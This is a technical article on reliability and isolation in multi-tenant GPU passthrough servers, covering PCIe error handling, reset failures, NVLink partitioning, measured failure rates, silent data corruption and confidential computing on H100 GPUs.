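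Before the crashes, the host had logged errors from the port directly above the GPU. The hardware had corrected each of them, and the error status was 0x00000000, which doesn't identify a fault. Nobody confirmed the cause. The only suggestion on the forum was that many GPUs don't reset properly, and mpl was waiting for a firmware update from NVIDIA.

Another Proxmox user, Alex, had two servers crash within about an hour while restarting virtual machines after maintenance. Two other servers with the same hardware had no trouble. A management controller, a small computer that monitors the server independently, reported a bus error on a GPU. Most of the kernel's logs stopped at the moment of the crash. Alex suspected the GPU but couldn't prove it.

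Each of these crashes would have stopped every guest on the server, including guests that had nothing to do with the GPU.

### Corrected, non-fatal and fatal errors

A PCIe device that detects an error can signal it in three ways, according to Oracle's *What are PCI Express AER errors about?*. It can return a completion with an error status, mark a packet as "poisoned" so that the receiver knows the data are bad, or send a separate error message. Advanced Error Reporting (AER) uses these error messages, which travel up to the root port. The root port records the sender's requester ID and can interrupt the CPU.

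AER sorts errors into three classes. *The PCI Express Advanced Error Reporting Driver Guide HOWTO* (Nguyen and Zhang, 2006) describes how the Linux kernel responds to each.

| Class | What happened | Can the link still be trusted? | What Linux does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | The hardware fixed the problem without losing data | Yes | Logs the error |
| Non-fatal | One transaction failed | Yes | Asks the affected drivers whether they can continue, and resets the device if any of them wants a reset |
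| Fatal | The link itself became unreliable | No | Resets the device, whatever the drivers answer |

The classes describe the state of the link, so a "non-fatal" error can still end a training job. Corrected errors are harmless individually but slow the link down if they are frequent. By default, Linux logs at most ten corrected or non-fatal errors of each type per device every five seconds. The log can therefore undercount a GPU's errors, so administrators need the kernel's error counters to get the total.

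AER covers only the PCIe links and the traffic on them. The GPU reports internal faults to its driver, which in passthrough runs in the guest, so the host may get no warning until the card stops responding.

### From a missing reply to a crashed host

Suppose four customers share a server. Each has a GPU below its own root port, and customer B's GPU stops answering.

1. Customer B's driver reads one of the GPU's registers. The root port sends the request on and starts a timer.
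2. No completion arrives. PCIe's default time limit is between 50 microseconds and 50 milliseconds, depending on the hardware. When it runs out, the root port records a completion timeout.
3. The CPU core still needs a value for its read. On most PC servers it gets all ones and carries on.
4. The root port reports the error. On some servers the report goes straight to Linux. On others the server's firmware receives it first and decides what to tell Linux.
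5. If the firmware classifies the error as fatal, it can write an error record and alert Linux with an NMI. Linux reads the record and panics, which means that it deliberately halts the whole host.

All four customers lose their virtual machines, although three of the GPUs were fine and the IOMMU kept each card out of the other customers' memory.

The kernel can't ignore an NMI, but the NMI doesn't crash the host by itself. By default, Linux logs an NMI it can't explain and tries to continue, but it panics if the firmware's record describes a fatal error.

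Halting makes sense if the fault may have corrupted data, because a host that kept running might write the corrupted data to disk. But halting is a poor response to a GPU that has only stopped responding. Gunthorpe considered servers that halt on a timeout unsuitable for virtual machines when he saw how guest writes had crashed hosts.

On mpl's server, the firmware had passed the corrected errors to Linux, which fits this path. But the log entries predate the crashes, so they can't confirm it.

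Linux handles AER only if the firmware hands over control at boot, because the results would be unpredictable if both tried to handle the same errors. The kernel's boot log lists the PCIe features that the firmware has handed over, so an operator can check for AER before putting several customers on the server.

### When VFIO can stop only one guest

If the error reaches Linux and Linux keeps running, the host can limit the damage. The kernel notifies vfio-pci, vfio-pci signals QEMU, and QEMU stops the guest that has the GPU. According to Satyanarayana K V P (2026), in *[RFC 0/1] Forward AER errors to guest*, QEMU does this for every uncorrected error. Williamson pointed out in the same thread that the signal doesn't distinguish non-fatal errors from fatal ones. The guest can't resume afterwards and has to be restarted.

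| What happens | Guest with the failing GPU | Other guests |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected error | Keeps running | Keep running |
| Uncorrected error, handled by Linux | Stops and has to restart | Keep running, unless their devices are below the same affected port |
| Error that the firmware declares fatal | Stops | Stop |
| Card fails to reset after its guest has shut down | Already off | Usually keep running until an administrator restarts the host |

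The exception in the second row comes from how Linux resets a device. Linux normally resets everything below the port above the device, which can include several GPUs if the error came from a port in a switch.

Another problem is that vfio-pci signals QEMU and then immediately reports to the kernel that the device can recover. The kernel may then reset the bus while the guest is still using the card, as the kernel developer Busch (2026) noted when he proposed a change.

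### Cards that don't come back from a reset

A server can also lose a GPU after the guest has gone, if the card doesn't recover from the reset between customers.

CloudRift, which rents out GPUs, had this problem in 2025 with NVIDIA's RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000. Cards stopped responding, usually after a few days of use or while a virtual machine was starting or shutting down. Trifonov (2025), in *Bug Bounty*, offered $1,000 for a fix and published the kernel's messages from one failure.

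| Seconds after the first message | What the host logged |
|---|---|
| 0 | The link to the GPU isn't working; trying again at the lowest speed |
| 1 | The attempt failed |
| 2 | The link is still down |
| 3 | GPU not ready 1 second after a function-level reset; waiting |
| 70 | GPU not ready after 65 seconds; giving up |
| 97 | Soft lockup: one CPU core stuck for 26 seconds |

A soft lockup means a core has been busy in the kernel for so long that nothing else could run on it. CloudRift tried repeating the reset, rescanning the PCIe bus and attaching NVIDIA's driver on the host. Trifonov worried that rescanning might disturb other customers' virtual machines. None of these steps brought the card back, so the company had to restart the whole server.

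A restart like this is less damaging than a panic if the rest of the host still works, because the operator can choose when to do it and warn people. It is still disruptive on a server with many GPUs. In *Passthrough RTX 6000/5090 CPU Soft BUG lockup, D3cold to D0*, tytanick reported similar failures among five RTX PRO 6000s and six RTX 5090s. One host held all five PRO 6000s, so recovering one card meant interrupting up to four others. The failures usually came between 1 and 48 hours after a guest had shut down, and tytanick couldn't reproduce them. One client's training job seemed to trigger them. Changing some display settings inside the guest stopped that, but tytanick noted that clients can do what they like in their own virtual machines.

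A failed reset can also crash the host. Another user in the thread had two consumer cards, an RTX 5060 Ti and an RTX 5070 Ti, and shutting down the virtual machine usually restarted the whole computer. Unloading NVIDIA's driver in the guest before each shutdown made the problem bearable, and a firmware update from NVIDIA stopped it. tytanick then installed the update too. Before the update, giving two of the GPUs to one guest had failed every time with a particular virtual BIOS. Afterwards it worked. tytanick thought the update had solved the main problem but was still waiting to be sure.

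In April 2026, kur1j reported a failure that did not affect the guests (*Proxmox 9.1.7 RTX 6000 Pro drops off PCI bus*). The server had eight RTX PRO 6000s, four of them assigned to virtual machines. The four unassigned cards disappeared from the bus after about a week, while the assigned ones worked normally. Being idle may have caused the failure, but the idle cards were also on different PCIe buses from the working ones, so the fault could have been in that part of the server. Someone on the forum suggested testing this by assigning one of the failing cards to a guest. kur1j had no newer BIOS to try.

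Reports like these show that the failures happen on servers from several manufacturers, but not how often, because people whose cards reset properly have little reason to write about it. Owners also tend to change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what helped. tytanick, for example, tried a new kernel, new driver settings and new firmware within a short time. CloudRift's account is more useful because the company ran several models, and its H100s, B200s and older RTX 4090s had no such trouble. The B200 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the two problem cards, so the problem doesn't affect the whole generation. But Trifonov doesn't give the number of cards or failures.

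### What "unknown header type 127" means

When CloudRift tried to start a virtual machine with one of the stuck cards, the management tool libvirt failed with the error "Unknown PCI header type '127'". The number means only that the card didn't respond, so it doesn't show what went wrong inside the GPU.

Byte 14 of a device's configuration space holds its header type. The top bit is 1 if the device has several functions. The other seven bits identify the layout of the registers, with 0 for an ordinary device and 1 for a bridge. Software masks off the top bit to get the layout alone.

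If there is no reply, the host fills in all ones, so the byte reads as 0xFF. Clearing the top bit gives:

1111 1111 AND 0111 1111 = 0111 1111 = 0x7F = 127

No layout has that number, so libvirt reports it as unknown. The Linux tool `lspci` prints the same value in hexadecimal, as "Unknown header type 7f".

Trifonov's other readings fit this explanation. Every byte displayed from the card's configuration space was ff. The link appeared to be 63 lanes wide, although a GPU has at most 16. The width is stored in six bits, and six ones in binary make 63. Linux still reported the correct manufacturer and model, only because it had saved those numbers when it first found the card.

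All the AER counters for the GPU were zero, but an error could still have occurred, because the port above the card has its own counters and a completion timeout would show up there. An operator who watches only the GPU's counters could therefore miss a dead card. Reading the manufacturer's number directly from configuration space is a better test, because a dead card returns 0xFFFF, which no manufacturer has as its number.

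The same message can have a very different cause. A customer of the server maker Supermicro got it with a Tesla T4, an older data-centre card. Supermicro attributed it to overheating, and reinstalling the card solved the problem.

### NVIDIA's fix runs in the guest

According to tytanick, NVIDIA reproduced the reset failure in July 2025. Trifonov later marked CloudRift's problem as resolved by a workaround from another forum and added that NVIDIA had acknowledged it. A list of changes in the NVIDIA forum thread *580 release feedback & discussion* includes a fix for soft lockups in vfio-pci after a virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU is powered off. GamingOnLinux (2025) matches the list to driver 580.105.08, which NVIDIA (2025) released on 6 November.

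The list doesn't describe how the fix works. But neither CloudRift nor tytanick normally ran NVIDIA's driver on the host, so on servers like theirs the new code would have to run in the guest. An operator can put the new driver in the system images it offers, but a customer with full control of the guest can install an old one. Firmware on the card is easier for the operator to keep up to date.

The new driver also doesn't seem to cover every case. The owner of an RTX PRO 5000 reported in *Nvidia-smi No devices were found Cannot initialize GSP firmware RM* that a Linux guest could use the card after a Windows guest shut down normally. If the host forced the Windows guest off, the Linux guest failed to start the GPU every time, even with driver 580.105.08. An area of memory that the card's management processor protects was still locked from the previous session. Resetting the bus from the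 host made the card drop off it entirely, and only restarting the host helped.

This is awkward for an operator who relies on stopping a guest to contain an error. When QEMU stops a guest abruptly, the GPU's driver can't shut the card down properly, and with a card like this one the operator might then have to restart the host. A hostile customer could also skip the clean shutdown on purpose.

NVIDIA's release notes list the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000 among the cards it supports for passthrough. They don't list any GeForce cards, the consumer line that includes the RTX 5070 Ti and 5090. An operator who rents out GeForce cards to save money has less reason to expect NVIDIA to fix the next fault.

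### Cutting off the card in hardware

Software can take a while to respond to an error, and a faulty card may keep sending bad packets in the meantime. With Downstream Port Containment (DPC), an optional feature of root ports and switches, a port disables the link as soon as it detects an uncorrected error or receives a message about one from the device below. The port then rejects new requests to the card, so CPU cores don't have to wait for each one to time out. Linux can later bring the link back up and try to recover the device.

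When customer B's GPU stops responding, DPC could limit the damage to that one card instead of letting the host crash. The first sign of trouble is a timeout on the CPU's own request, which basic DPC doesn't handle, so the root port needs a further optional extension. The result also depends on the firmware, which could still treat the error as fatal and bring the host down.

DPC cuts off everything below the port. If that port leads to a switch with four GPUs, one bad card can take the other three offline. An operator can limit this by using switches with DPC on each downstream port. The guest also loses its GPU mid-task, and if the port is set to react to non-fatal errors, this can happen after a fault the driver might have recovered from. DPC can't repair a card, so one that doesn't recover from a reset will still be missing when the link comes back.

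IBM's POWER servers have had a comparable system, Enhanced Error Handling (EEH), for many years. The hardware isolates the failing part of the PCIe tree, and the kernel then resets and restores it. EEH also works with devices assigned to guests. In November 2025, IBM's alert *EEH errors when a PCI device is reassigned from host to guest* warned about a vfio-pci setting that puts idle devices into a low-power state. The guest may try to use a device without detecting that it is in this state, which causes a bus error. EEH recovers the device each time, but frequent recoveries can slow it down or make it unavailable for short periods.

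IBM's workaround is to load vfio-pci with `disable_idle_d3=Y`, which keeps the devices awake and uses more electricity. tytanick had already turned on the same option on an AMD server, and the GPUs failed anyway. A low-power state also appears in tytanick's error messages, but the cause was probably different.

AER, DPC and EEH all need an error to react to. *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell WS*, a 2026 post on NVIDIA's forum, reports that a test program for vLLM, software that runs language models, could freeze an entire workstation. The machine logged no AER error, no machine check and no warning from the GPU's driver, and only cutting the power brought it back. The program ran without a virtual machine, and the author didn't know whether anyone else could reproduce the freeze. If a guest could cause the same freeze, AER, DPC and EEH would not help the server's other customers.

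### Telling the guest about the error

Stopping the guest protects the host, but it is drastic when the GPU's driver might be able to handle the error. On a physical machine, Linux would let the driver try. In 2025 and 2026, several developers tried to make the same thing possible for drivers inside guests.

In *Error recovery for vfio-pci devices on s390x*, Ali (2026) proposed a four-step process for doing this on IBM's mainframes, where Linux had previously ignored errors on devices assigned to guests.

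1. The mainframe's firmware reports the error to the host. vfio-pci stores the error code and signals QEMU.
2. QEMU reads the code and passes the error on to the guest.
3. The device's driver in the guest asks for a reset.
4. QEMU intercepts the request, and vfio-pci resets the real device on the host.

Wunner (2025), another kernel developer, had questioned the last two steps when he reviewed an earlier version. He expected the guest's driver only to recommend a response, as a driver on the host would, and the host to carry out its normal recovery. Ali replied that the host did perform the reset, and that VFIO had no other way for QEMU to request one.

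Some of Ali's patches deal with the all-ones problem. Before a reset, the kernel saves the device's configuration to restore afterwards. Without the patches, if the device has stopped answering, the kernel would save all ones and later write them back as if they were real settings. The patches make the kernel check for this first. In June 2026 Ali posted the eighteenth version of the series, now split into smaller parts to make it easier to merge.

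Busch wanted a solution for every kind of computer. His proposal adds a checkpoint so that the kernel doesn't proceed with recovery while the guest is still using the device. It works only if QEMU supports it.

In July 2026, Satyanarayana K V P proposed something simpler, a new QEMU option that would pass AER errors to the guest and let it keep running. Williamson objected that the signal marks the start of the host's recovery, when drivers are supposed to stop touching the device, so letting the guest continue "does the opposite of that". Winiarski, who also works at Intel, said they mainly had virtual functions in mind, where a driver on the host can repair the card. With a whole GPU, he thought the guest's driver would probably have to give up the card, but in most cases he still preferred that to restarting the virtual machine.

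Williamson sketched a more thorough design in which vfio-pci would block all access to the card as soon as an error occurred, and QEMU would pause the guest while the host recovered. If recovery worked, the guest would resume and receive a suitable error, so its driver could set up the GPU again. If recovery failed, QEMU could remove the card from the guest as though someone had unplugged it. Kolothum Thodi, an NVIDIA developer, planned to look into this approach.

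Even this design would work only if the host survived the original error. A reset during recovery would still erase the GPU's memory, so a training job would have to go back to its last checkpoint.

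## Servers with eight GPUs: shared links, shared power and measured failure rates

Servers for training large models usually hold eight GPUs on one board. An operator can assign each GPU to a different guest, and the IOMMU will limit which parts of main memory each card can access, as it does on a server with one card. But the eight GPUs can also exchange data over NVLink, and neither the IOMMU nor ACS checks that traffic.

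On a server with eight H100s, each GPU has 18 NVLinks. They lead to four NVSwitches, chips that carry traffic from any GPU to any other. Two of the switches take four links from each GPU and the other two take five. If one customer rents the whole board, this network needs no internal boundaries. A customer with a single GPU doesn't need NVLink, so the operator can turn the links off. Isolation is harder when a customer rents two or four GPUs, because the operator has to connect them to each other but not to anyone else's.

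### Who controls the switches

A program called Fabric Manager controls which GPUs can communicate. NVIDIA's guide to the program warns that untrusted virtual machines must not control the switches that separate them, and describes three ways to prevent this.

| | Full passthrough | Shared NVSwitch | vGPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guest receives | GPUs and switches | GPUs only | Virtual GPUs |
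| Where Fabric Manager runs | In the guest | In a separate, trusted virtual machine | On the host |
| Main drawback | With H100s, guests can have only one GPU or all eight | Needs close integration with the hypervisor | Needs NVIDIA's driver on the host |

With full passthrough, an operator can split an older A100 server by giving each pair of GPUs its own switch, but each GPU then keeps only two of its 12 links. The hypervisor has to filter the guest's writes to the switch's registers, or the guest could turn the other links back on. The guest's other PCIe devices could bypass that filter by writing to the registers by DMA, so the hypervisor must also stop them from reaching the switch, which the IOMMU helps it do.

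NVIDIA recommends the shared arrangement, and OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager* describes its use on a cloud platform. A small "service VM" owns all the switches, and the customers' guests can't see them. Fabric Manager offers a fixed list of partitions, which are sets of GPUs that may exchange data over NVLink. An H100 server has 15 by default: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with a single GPU and no links. The hypervisor starts a guest with two GPUs in four steps.

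1. It chooses a free partition, such as GPUs 1 and 3.
2. It looks up the PCIe addresses of those two GPUs in its own list.
3. It asks Fabric Manager to activate the partition. Fabric Manager sets the switches to carry traffic between GPUs 1 and 3 and to refuse traffic to any GPU outside the partition.
4. It assigns the two GPUs to the guest and starts it.

A mistake in step 2 could go unnoticed. On H100 servers, Fabric Manager identifies GPUs by their position on the board and leaves their PCIe addresses blank. Suppose customer A should get GPUs 1 and 3 and customer B should get GPUs 2 and 4, but the hypervisor's list swaps GPUs 2 and 3. Customer A then receives GPUs 1 and 2, while the switches connect GPU 1 to GPU 3 and GPU 2 to GPU 4. Each of A's GPUs has an open path to one of B's, even though every IOMMU table on the server is correct, and a hostile driver could try to read B's model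 through that path.

NVIDIA's `nvswitch-audit` tool reads the switches' routing tables and prints the number of open links between each pair of GPUs. NVIDIA recommends running it regularly as partitions start and end. In this example the tool would show exactly the connections the operator had requested, so the operator would also have to check which physical GPUs each guest received. The tool doesn't work on servers with the newer B200.

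The H100 also added a channel between guests and the service VM. On A100 servers, Fabric Manager finishes setting up the GPUs' links before the guest starts. On H100 servers, the guest's GPUs send special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager while the guest is running. A hostile guest can therefore send input to the software that controls every customer's links, which must handle it as safely as the host handles network packets.

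Some newer systems extend NVLink across several servers. Each link in these systems also belongs to one tenant at a time, and NVIDIA advises pausing customers' workloads before changing the partitions.

### When a GPU, a link or a switch fails

Fabric Manager's response to a component that is already broken at start-up depends on the generation of the server.

| What is broken | A100 server | H100 server |
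|---|---|---|
| A GPU | Fabric Manager withdraws every partition that includes it | Fabric Manager still lists every partition |
| A link between a GPU and a switch | Fabric Manager withdraws that GPU's partitions or turns off the switch, depending on a setting | NVIDIA's management tool shows the link as inactive |
| A switch | Only single-GPU partitions remain, or all remain with five-sixths of the bandwidth, depending on a setting | GPUs can't join the NVLink network, and GPU programs fail to start |

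The operator of an H100 server therefore has to keep its own record of bad GPUs. If GPU 3 fails, the operator should stop offering four of the 15 partitions: GPU 3 alone, the pair with GPU 1, the group of GPUs 1 to 4, and the full set of eight. The other 11 are still usable.

If a link between a GPU and a switch has a fatal error while customers are working, the programs on that GPU stop, and usually only one guest is affected. But for servers older than the B200, NVIDIA lists 20 switch errors that are always fatal to the whole NVLink network, such as a halted controller or an overflowing buffer. The operator then has to shut down the guests on every partition and either restart the host or reset all the GPUs and switches, so customers with healthy GPUs and correct partitions lose their work too.

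If the service VM crashes, the switches keep their settings and running guests continue, but the operator can't start or stop partitions. Restarting the service VM sets up the switches again and disrupts those guests. If only the Fabric Manager program has stopped, the hypervisor can avoid that disruption by restarting the program and giving it a list of the active partitions within 60 seconds.

### How far errors spread on Delta

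The forum posts about failing cards don't give failure rates, but *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports them for Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The study covered 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. It counted the serious errors that NVIDIA's driver had written to the servers' logs, treating repeats within five seconds as one error. If a job failed within 20 seconds of an error on one of its GPUs, the study attributed the failure to the GPU.

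The A100s had 1,922 NVLink errors, and 42% of these spread to other GPUs in the same server. The researchers inferred the spread from timing, counting cases where an error on a second GPU followed within five seconds. Most of Delta's A100 servers have four GPUs, which limits how far an error can spread. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same machine, covers a different period and reports 35 NVLink errors that affected all eight GPUs in a server, although Delta has only six eight-GPU servers.

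| Error on an A100 | Jobs that encountered it | Jobs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid memory access | 3,543 | 3,206 (90%) |
| NVLink error | 80 | 43 (54%) |
| Lost contact with the power-management unit | 41 | 40 (98%) |
| Management processor not responding | 31 | 31 (100%) |
| Memory error confined to one program | 5 | 5 (100%) |

The first row includes bugs in users' own programs, so it overstates the hardware's share. Jobs survive NVLink errors more often because the link resends damaged packets and many jobs hardly use it. Every job in the last row failed because the GPU confines such an error by stopping the affected program. Of about 1.42 million jobs, 3,359 failed alongside a GPU error, or roughly one in 420.

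Delta's H100s had no NVLink errors, but they are weak evidence about eight-GPU servers because each shares a module with its own CPU, in servers with four such modules. The researchers think this tighter packaging partly explains the improvement. Uncorrectable memory errors were more frequent on the H100s, with one every 88,768 hours per GPU on average, compared with one every 283,271 hours for the A100s. Much of that gap comes from the H100 having 2.4 times as much memory, and the averages are based on only 24 and 34 errors.

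Ten A100s became unreachable over PCIe, the failure that CloudRift and others had reported. That is one failure for every 110 years of GPU use, or one every 14 years on a server with eight GPUs. The rate could be much higher on a rental server, because Delta doesn't pass its cards from one guest to the next, and many of the failures reported on the forums happened during that handover.

Repairs also affect users whose GPUs are working. Resetting one GPU would have meant reloading drivers and other software, so Delta's staff waited for the other jobs on the server to finish and then reset the whole server. Servicing took 0.88 hours on average for an A100 server and 2.2 hours for an H100 server, but one case took 23 hours. Waiting would be harder for a cloud operator, since a customer's virtual machine may have no scheduled end.

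### Interruptions in Meta's training jobs

In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and the job was interrupted about every three hours. GPU and NVLink faults caused 30% of the interruptions and GPU memory another 17%, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026).

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later job at Meta that ran on about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, any one server would interrupt the job about once every 14 months.

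| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (HBM3) | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% |
| Kernel faults and system reboots | 77 | 11.4% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Numerical errors, including silent corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Cooling and heat | 3 | 0.4% |
| All other causes | 173 | 25.5% |

Faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause. Its share fell after Meta's engineers dealt with particular kinds of failure and began removing malfunctioning GPUs sooner. The share from PCIe problems rose from negligible to 18%. Some of these problems came from a firmware bug in solid-state drives and others from GPUs that reported PCIe errors.

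An interruption doesn't always mean broken hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) points out that operators sometimes remove a server as a precaution, so counting removed servers can also overstate hardware failures.

One faulty GPU can stop thousands of others in a large training job because they all wait for each other at every step. Meta estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Its new software restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the failed one while the rest continue, which raises the figure to 80%. A hypervisor can't contain faults this way because the GPUs depend on each other through the customer's own program.

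Neither Delta nor Meta measured how often a GPU brings down a host that runs virtual machines. Failure data come mostly from clusters that run jobs directly on the server, with NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. Passthrough moves the driver into the guest, but it adds resets between customers and depends more on how the host's firmware handles PCIe errors. The nearest available figures are for whole servers. Delta's staff recorded 27 lockups of A100 servers, or one per 9.6 server-years, and nine of H100 servers, or one per 6.8 server-years. Meta recorded 77 kernel faults and reboots, or about one per 10 server-years. GPUs probably caused only some of these failures, so the figures don't measure the risk that passthrough adds.

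### Shared power, cooling and management

Customers on the same server usually depend on the same power supplies, cooling system and management controller. Page tables can't isolate them from a power cut or a failed pump, because neither involves a memory request.

Such failures are rare but affect many people at once. Delta had eight system-wide outages between January 2022 and May 2024. A tornado caused one by making the power supply fluctuate, and GPU errors caused none. In Meta's table, only three interruptions came from cooling or heat, but a cooling failure that affects many servers can still count as one interruption.

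Heat can also slow a server without stopping it. NVIDIA warns that an overheated NVSwitch may reduce its links to a single lane. In the shared arrangement, the same switches carry several customers' traffic, so one customer's heavy job could slow another's.

The management controller can read the state of the GPUs and switches over a separate, slow connection. This is useful with passthrough because the GPU's own error messages go to the guest. But the controller can typically also cut the server's power, so a fault or intruder in the controller could stop all eight GPUs, however the IOMMU is configured.

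### A GPU that returns wrong answers

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty processor produces a wrong result and the hardware gives no sign of it, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). The cause is a defect in the chip, unlike Rowhammer, which attackers can use to corrupt data in GPU memory. ECC can't catch a calculation error because it checks whether data have changed since they were stored, and the result was already wrong by then. The IOMMU allows the GPU to write the wrong result to a buffer because the GPU has permission to use that buffer.

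During training, the customer's own software can spread the error. Suppose eight GPUs each calculate how much to change one of the model's weights, then average their answers. Seven correctly get 0.02, but the faulty one gets 8. The average is (7 × 0.02 + 8) / 8, or about 1.02, which is 51 times too large, and all eight GPUs apply it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance that one such corrupted value can contaminate the update on every GPU in a job.

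*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied real servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. Wrong values were generally infrequent, but some were wrong by large factors. In a similar case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers there found the faulty server by working out which machine held that part of the model.

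Salpekar and colleagues recorded 37 numerical interruptions, or about one every eight days per 1,000 servers. The true rate of silent corruption could be higher or lower, because the count includes some other errors and misses any corruption that nobody noticed. The engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. A defective GPU in a rental server could pass from customer to customer, because a reset doesn't repair the chip.

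Meta now looks for such machines by running the same short training job several times, with settings that make every calculation repeatable. The saved models should be identical, so any difference points to a faulty server. An operator who rents out GPUs could run this test between customers, in the trusted virtual machine that NVIDIA recommends for health checks. A short test will miss some bad GPUs, because many defects appear only under certain conditions or after long use. Customers who need more assurance can repeat part of their work on a different server and compare the results.

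## Confidential GPUs: protecting the workload from the host

An AI company that runs its model on a rented server puts the model's weights on a machine that someone else controls. The cloud provider's administrators, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, could copy the weights from the guest's memory, from the GPU's memory or from the link between them. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to protect the guest from the host, the reverse of the usual problem.

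An ordinary IOMMU doesn't protect the workload from the host, because the host programs it. Suppose part of the model is at guest-physical address 0x40000000, which the host has mapped to host-physical address 0x380000000. An administrator can add an entry for 0x380000000 to the page tables of the host's own network card and have the card send that page to another computer. The IOMMU finds a valid entry with read permission and allows the access. The administrator could also read the page without DMA, using an ordinary program on the host.

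### A guest that the host can't read

NVIDIA's design depends on a CPU that can protect a guest from its hypervisor. Intel's version of this feature is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the guest's private memory with a key that the host never receives. The host still decides when the guest runs and how much memory it gets, but it can't read what the guest stores there.

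The guest also has some shared memory, which the host and its devices can access. Shared memory is enough for a network card, because the guest can encrypt its data first and the card only has to transmit it. A GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, so the guest must be able to trust the GPU.

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, a firewall on the card blocks the host from most of the GPU's registers and from a protected region of its memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025; first released as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*) reports a test of this firewall on an H100. The researchers read the card's 16 MB register region four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero. With it on, 99.78%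 returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned values. NVIDIA doesn't publish a description of these registers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of them would help an attacker.

### How a GPU proves what it is

A dishonest host could give the guest software that imitates a GPU, or a real GPU with altered firmware. Attestation is meant to expose either. The GPU signs a report about itself with a key that the host can't obtain, and the guest checks the report before using the GPU.

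1. When NVIDIA makes the GPU, it burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. At start-up, the GPU checks the signatures on its firmware. It combines its secret with the firmware's measurements, or fingerprints, to produce an attestation key.
3. The guest checks the GPU's chain of certificates against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
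4. The GPU sends a report with 64 measurements, signed with the attestation key.
5. The guest compares the measurements with NVIDIA's list of approved values. If they match, it can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which the GPU accepts work.

The same check should reveal firmware that a former tenant altered.

The customer is usually remote and has to check the guest as well. For this, the CPU platform produces a signed report, called a quote, which includes measurements of the software that the guest started with. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, describes a system the company built to combine the two checks. The customer's computer sends the guest a random number. The guest creates a certificate for an encrypted connection and puts the random number and a fingerprint of the certificate into its quote. The number shows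 that the quote is new, and the fingerprint ties the quote to that connection. The customer then checks the GPU's report and uploads the workload over the same connection. If the host tried to switch the customer to another machine partway through, the certificate wouldn't match.

A genuine GPU can fail attestation even when nobody has attacked it. NVIDIA warns that this can happen to a Hopper GPU after a repair that permanently turns off a faulty memory channel. The repair changes the card's measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the new values.

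### Moving data through a staging buffer

The host controls the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU, so the guest and the GPU encrypt what they send across it. NVIDIA's driver in the guest and the GPU's management processor first agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 are for the GPU's eight copy engines. Each engine has four, with separate keys for each direction and for the kernel and ordinary programs. Copying some of the model's weights to the GPU then takes four steps.

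1. NVIDIA's software encrypts the weights in the guest's private memory and adds an authentication tag, which depends on both the data and the key.
2. It copies the encrypted weights to a staging buffer in shared memory.
3. The GPU reads the buffer by DMA. The IOMMU allows this because the host has mapped the buffer for the card.
4. The GPU checks the tag and decrypts the weights into the protected region of its own memory.

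The host can read only encrypted data from the buffer. If it changes the data, the authentication tag no longer matches. If it resends an old message, verification also fails, because the two sides advance a counter with each message.

With staging buffers, the card can't reach the guest's private memory. This should also make it harder for a hostile GPU program to take over the guest's kernel, as it could with ordinary passthrough, although Rowhammer's effect in this mode is unknown.

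### What a host could still learn from an H100

Gu and colleagues traced six data paths between the guest and an H100. They found that most of the commands and data were encrypted or signed, but some of the surrounding information was not.

The clearest leak was in the queue of messages between the driver and the GPU's management processor. The messages were encrypted, but the queue's headers and the pointers to the next message were not. Slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explain that a host could find the queue in a large memory by searching for a location that holds its own address, because the first entry in the queue's address table is the table's own address. The host could then follow the driver's activity. It might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers.

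The signals that tell the driver when the GPU has finished erasing memory were also unprotected, so a host could tamper with them. Timing was a weaker leak, because a 4,096-byte transfer took noticeably longer than a small one. The researchers did not obtain the contents of a model from any of these leaks, but they recommended encrypting the queue headers and making transfer times less revealing.

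The researchers couldn't check the data path through CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, because its main components are closed-source. This path matters most to an AI company because it carries the model weights and users' data. The researchers could see CUDA fetching encryption keys but had to infer how it used them. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

### What CENSUS found on Google Cloud

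CENSUS tested confidential guests with Intel TDX and H100s in early 2025, when Google was offering them as a preview. Attestation worked for both the CPU and the GPU, but Intel's service for checking the two together didn't work on Google Cloud, so CENSUS had to link the checks itself.

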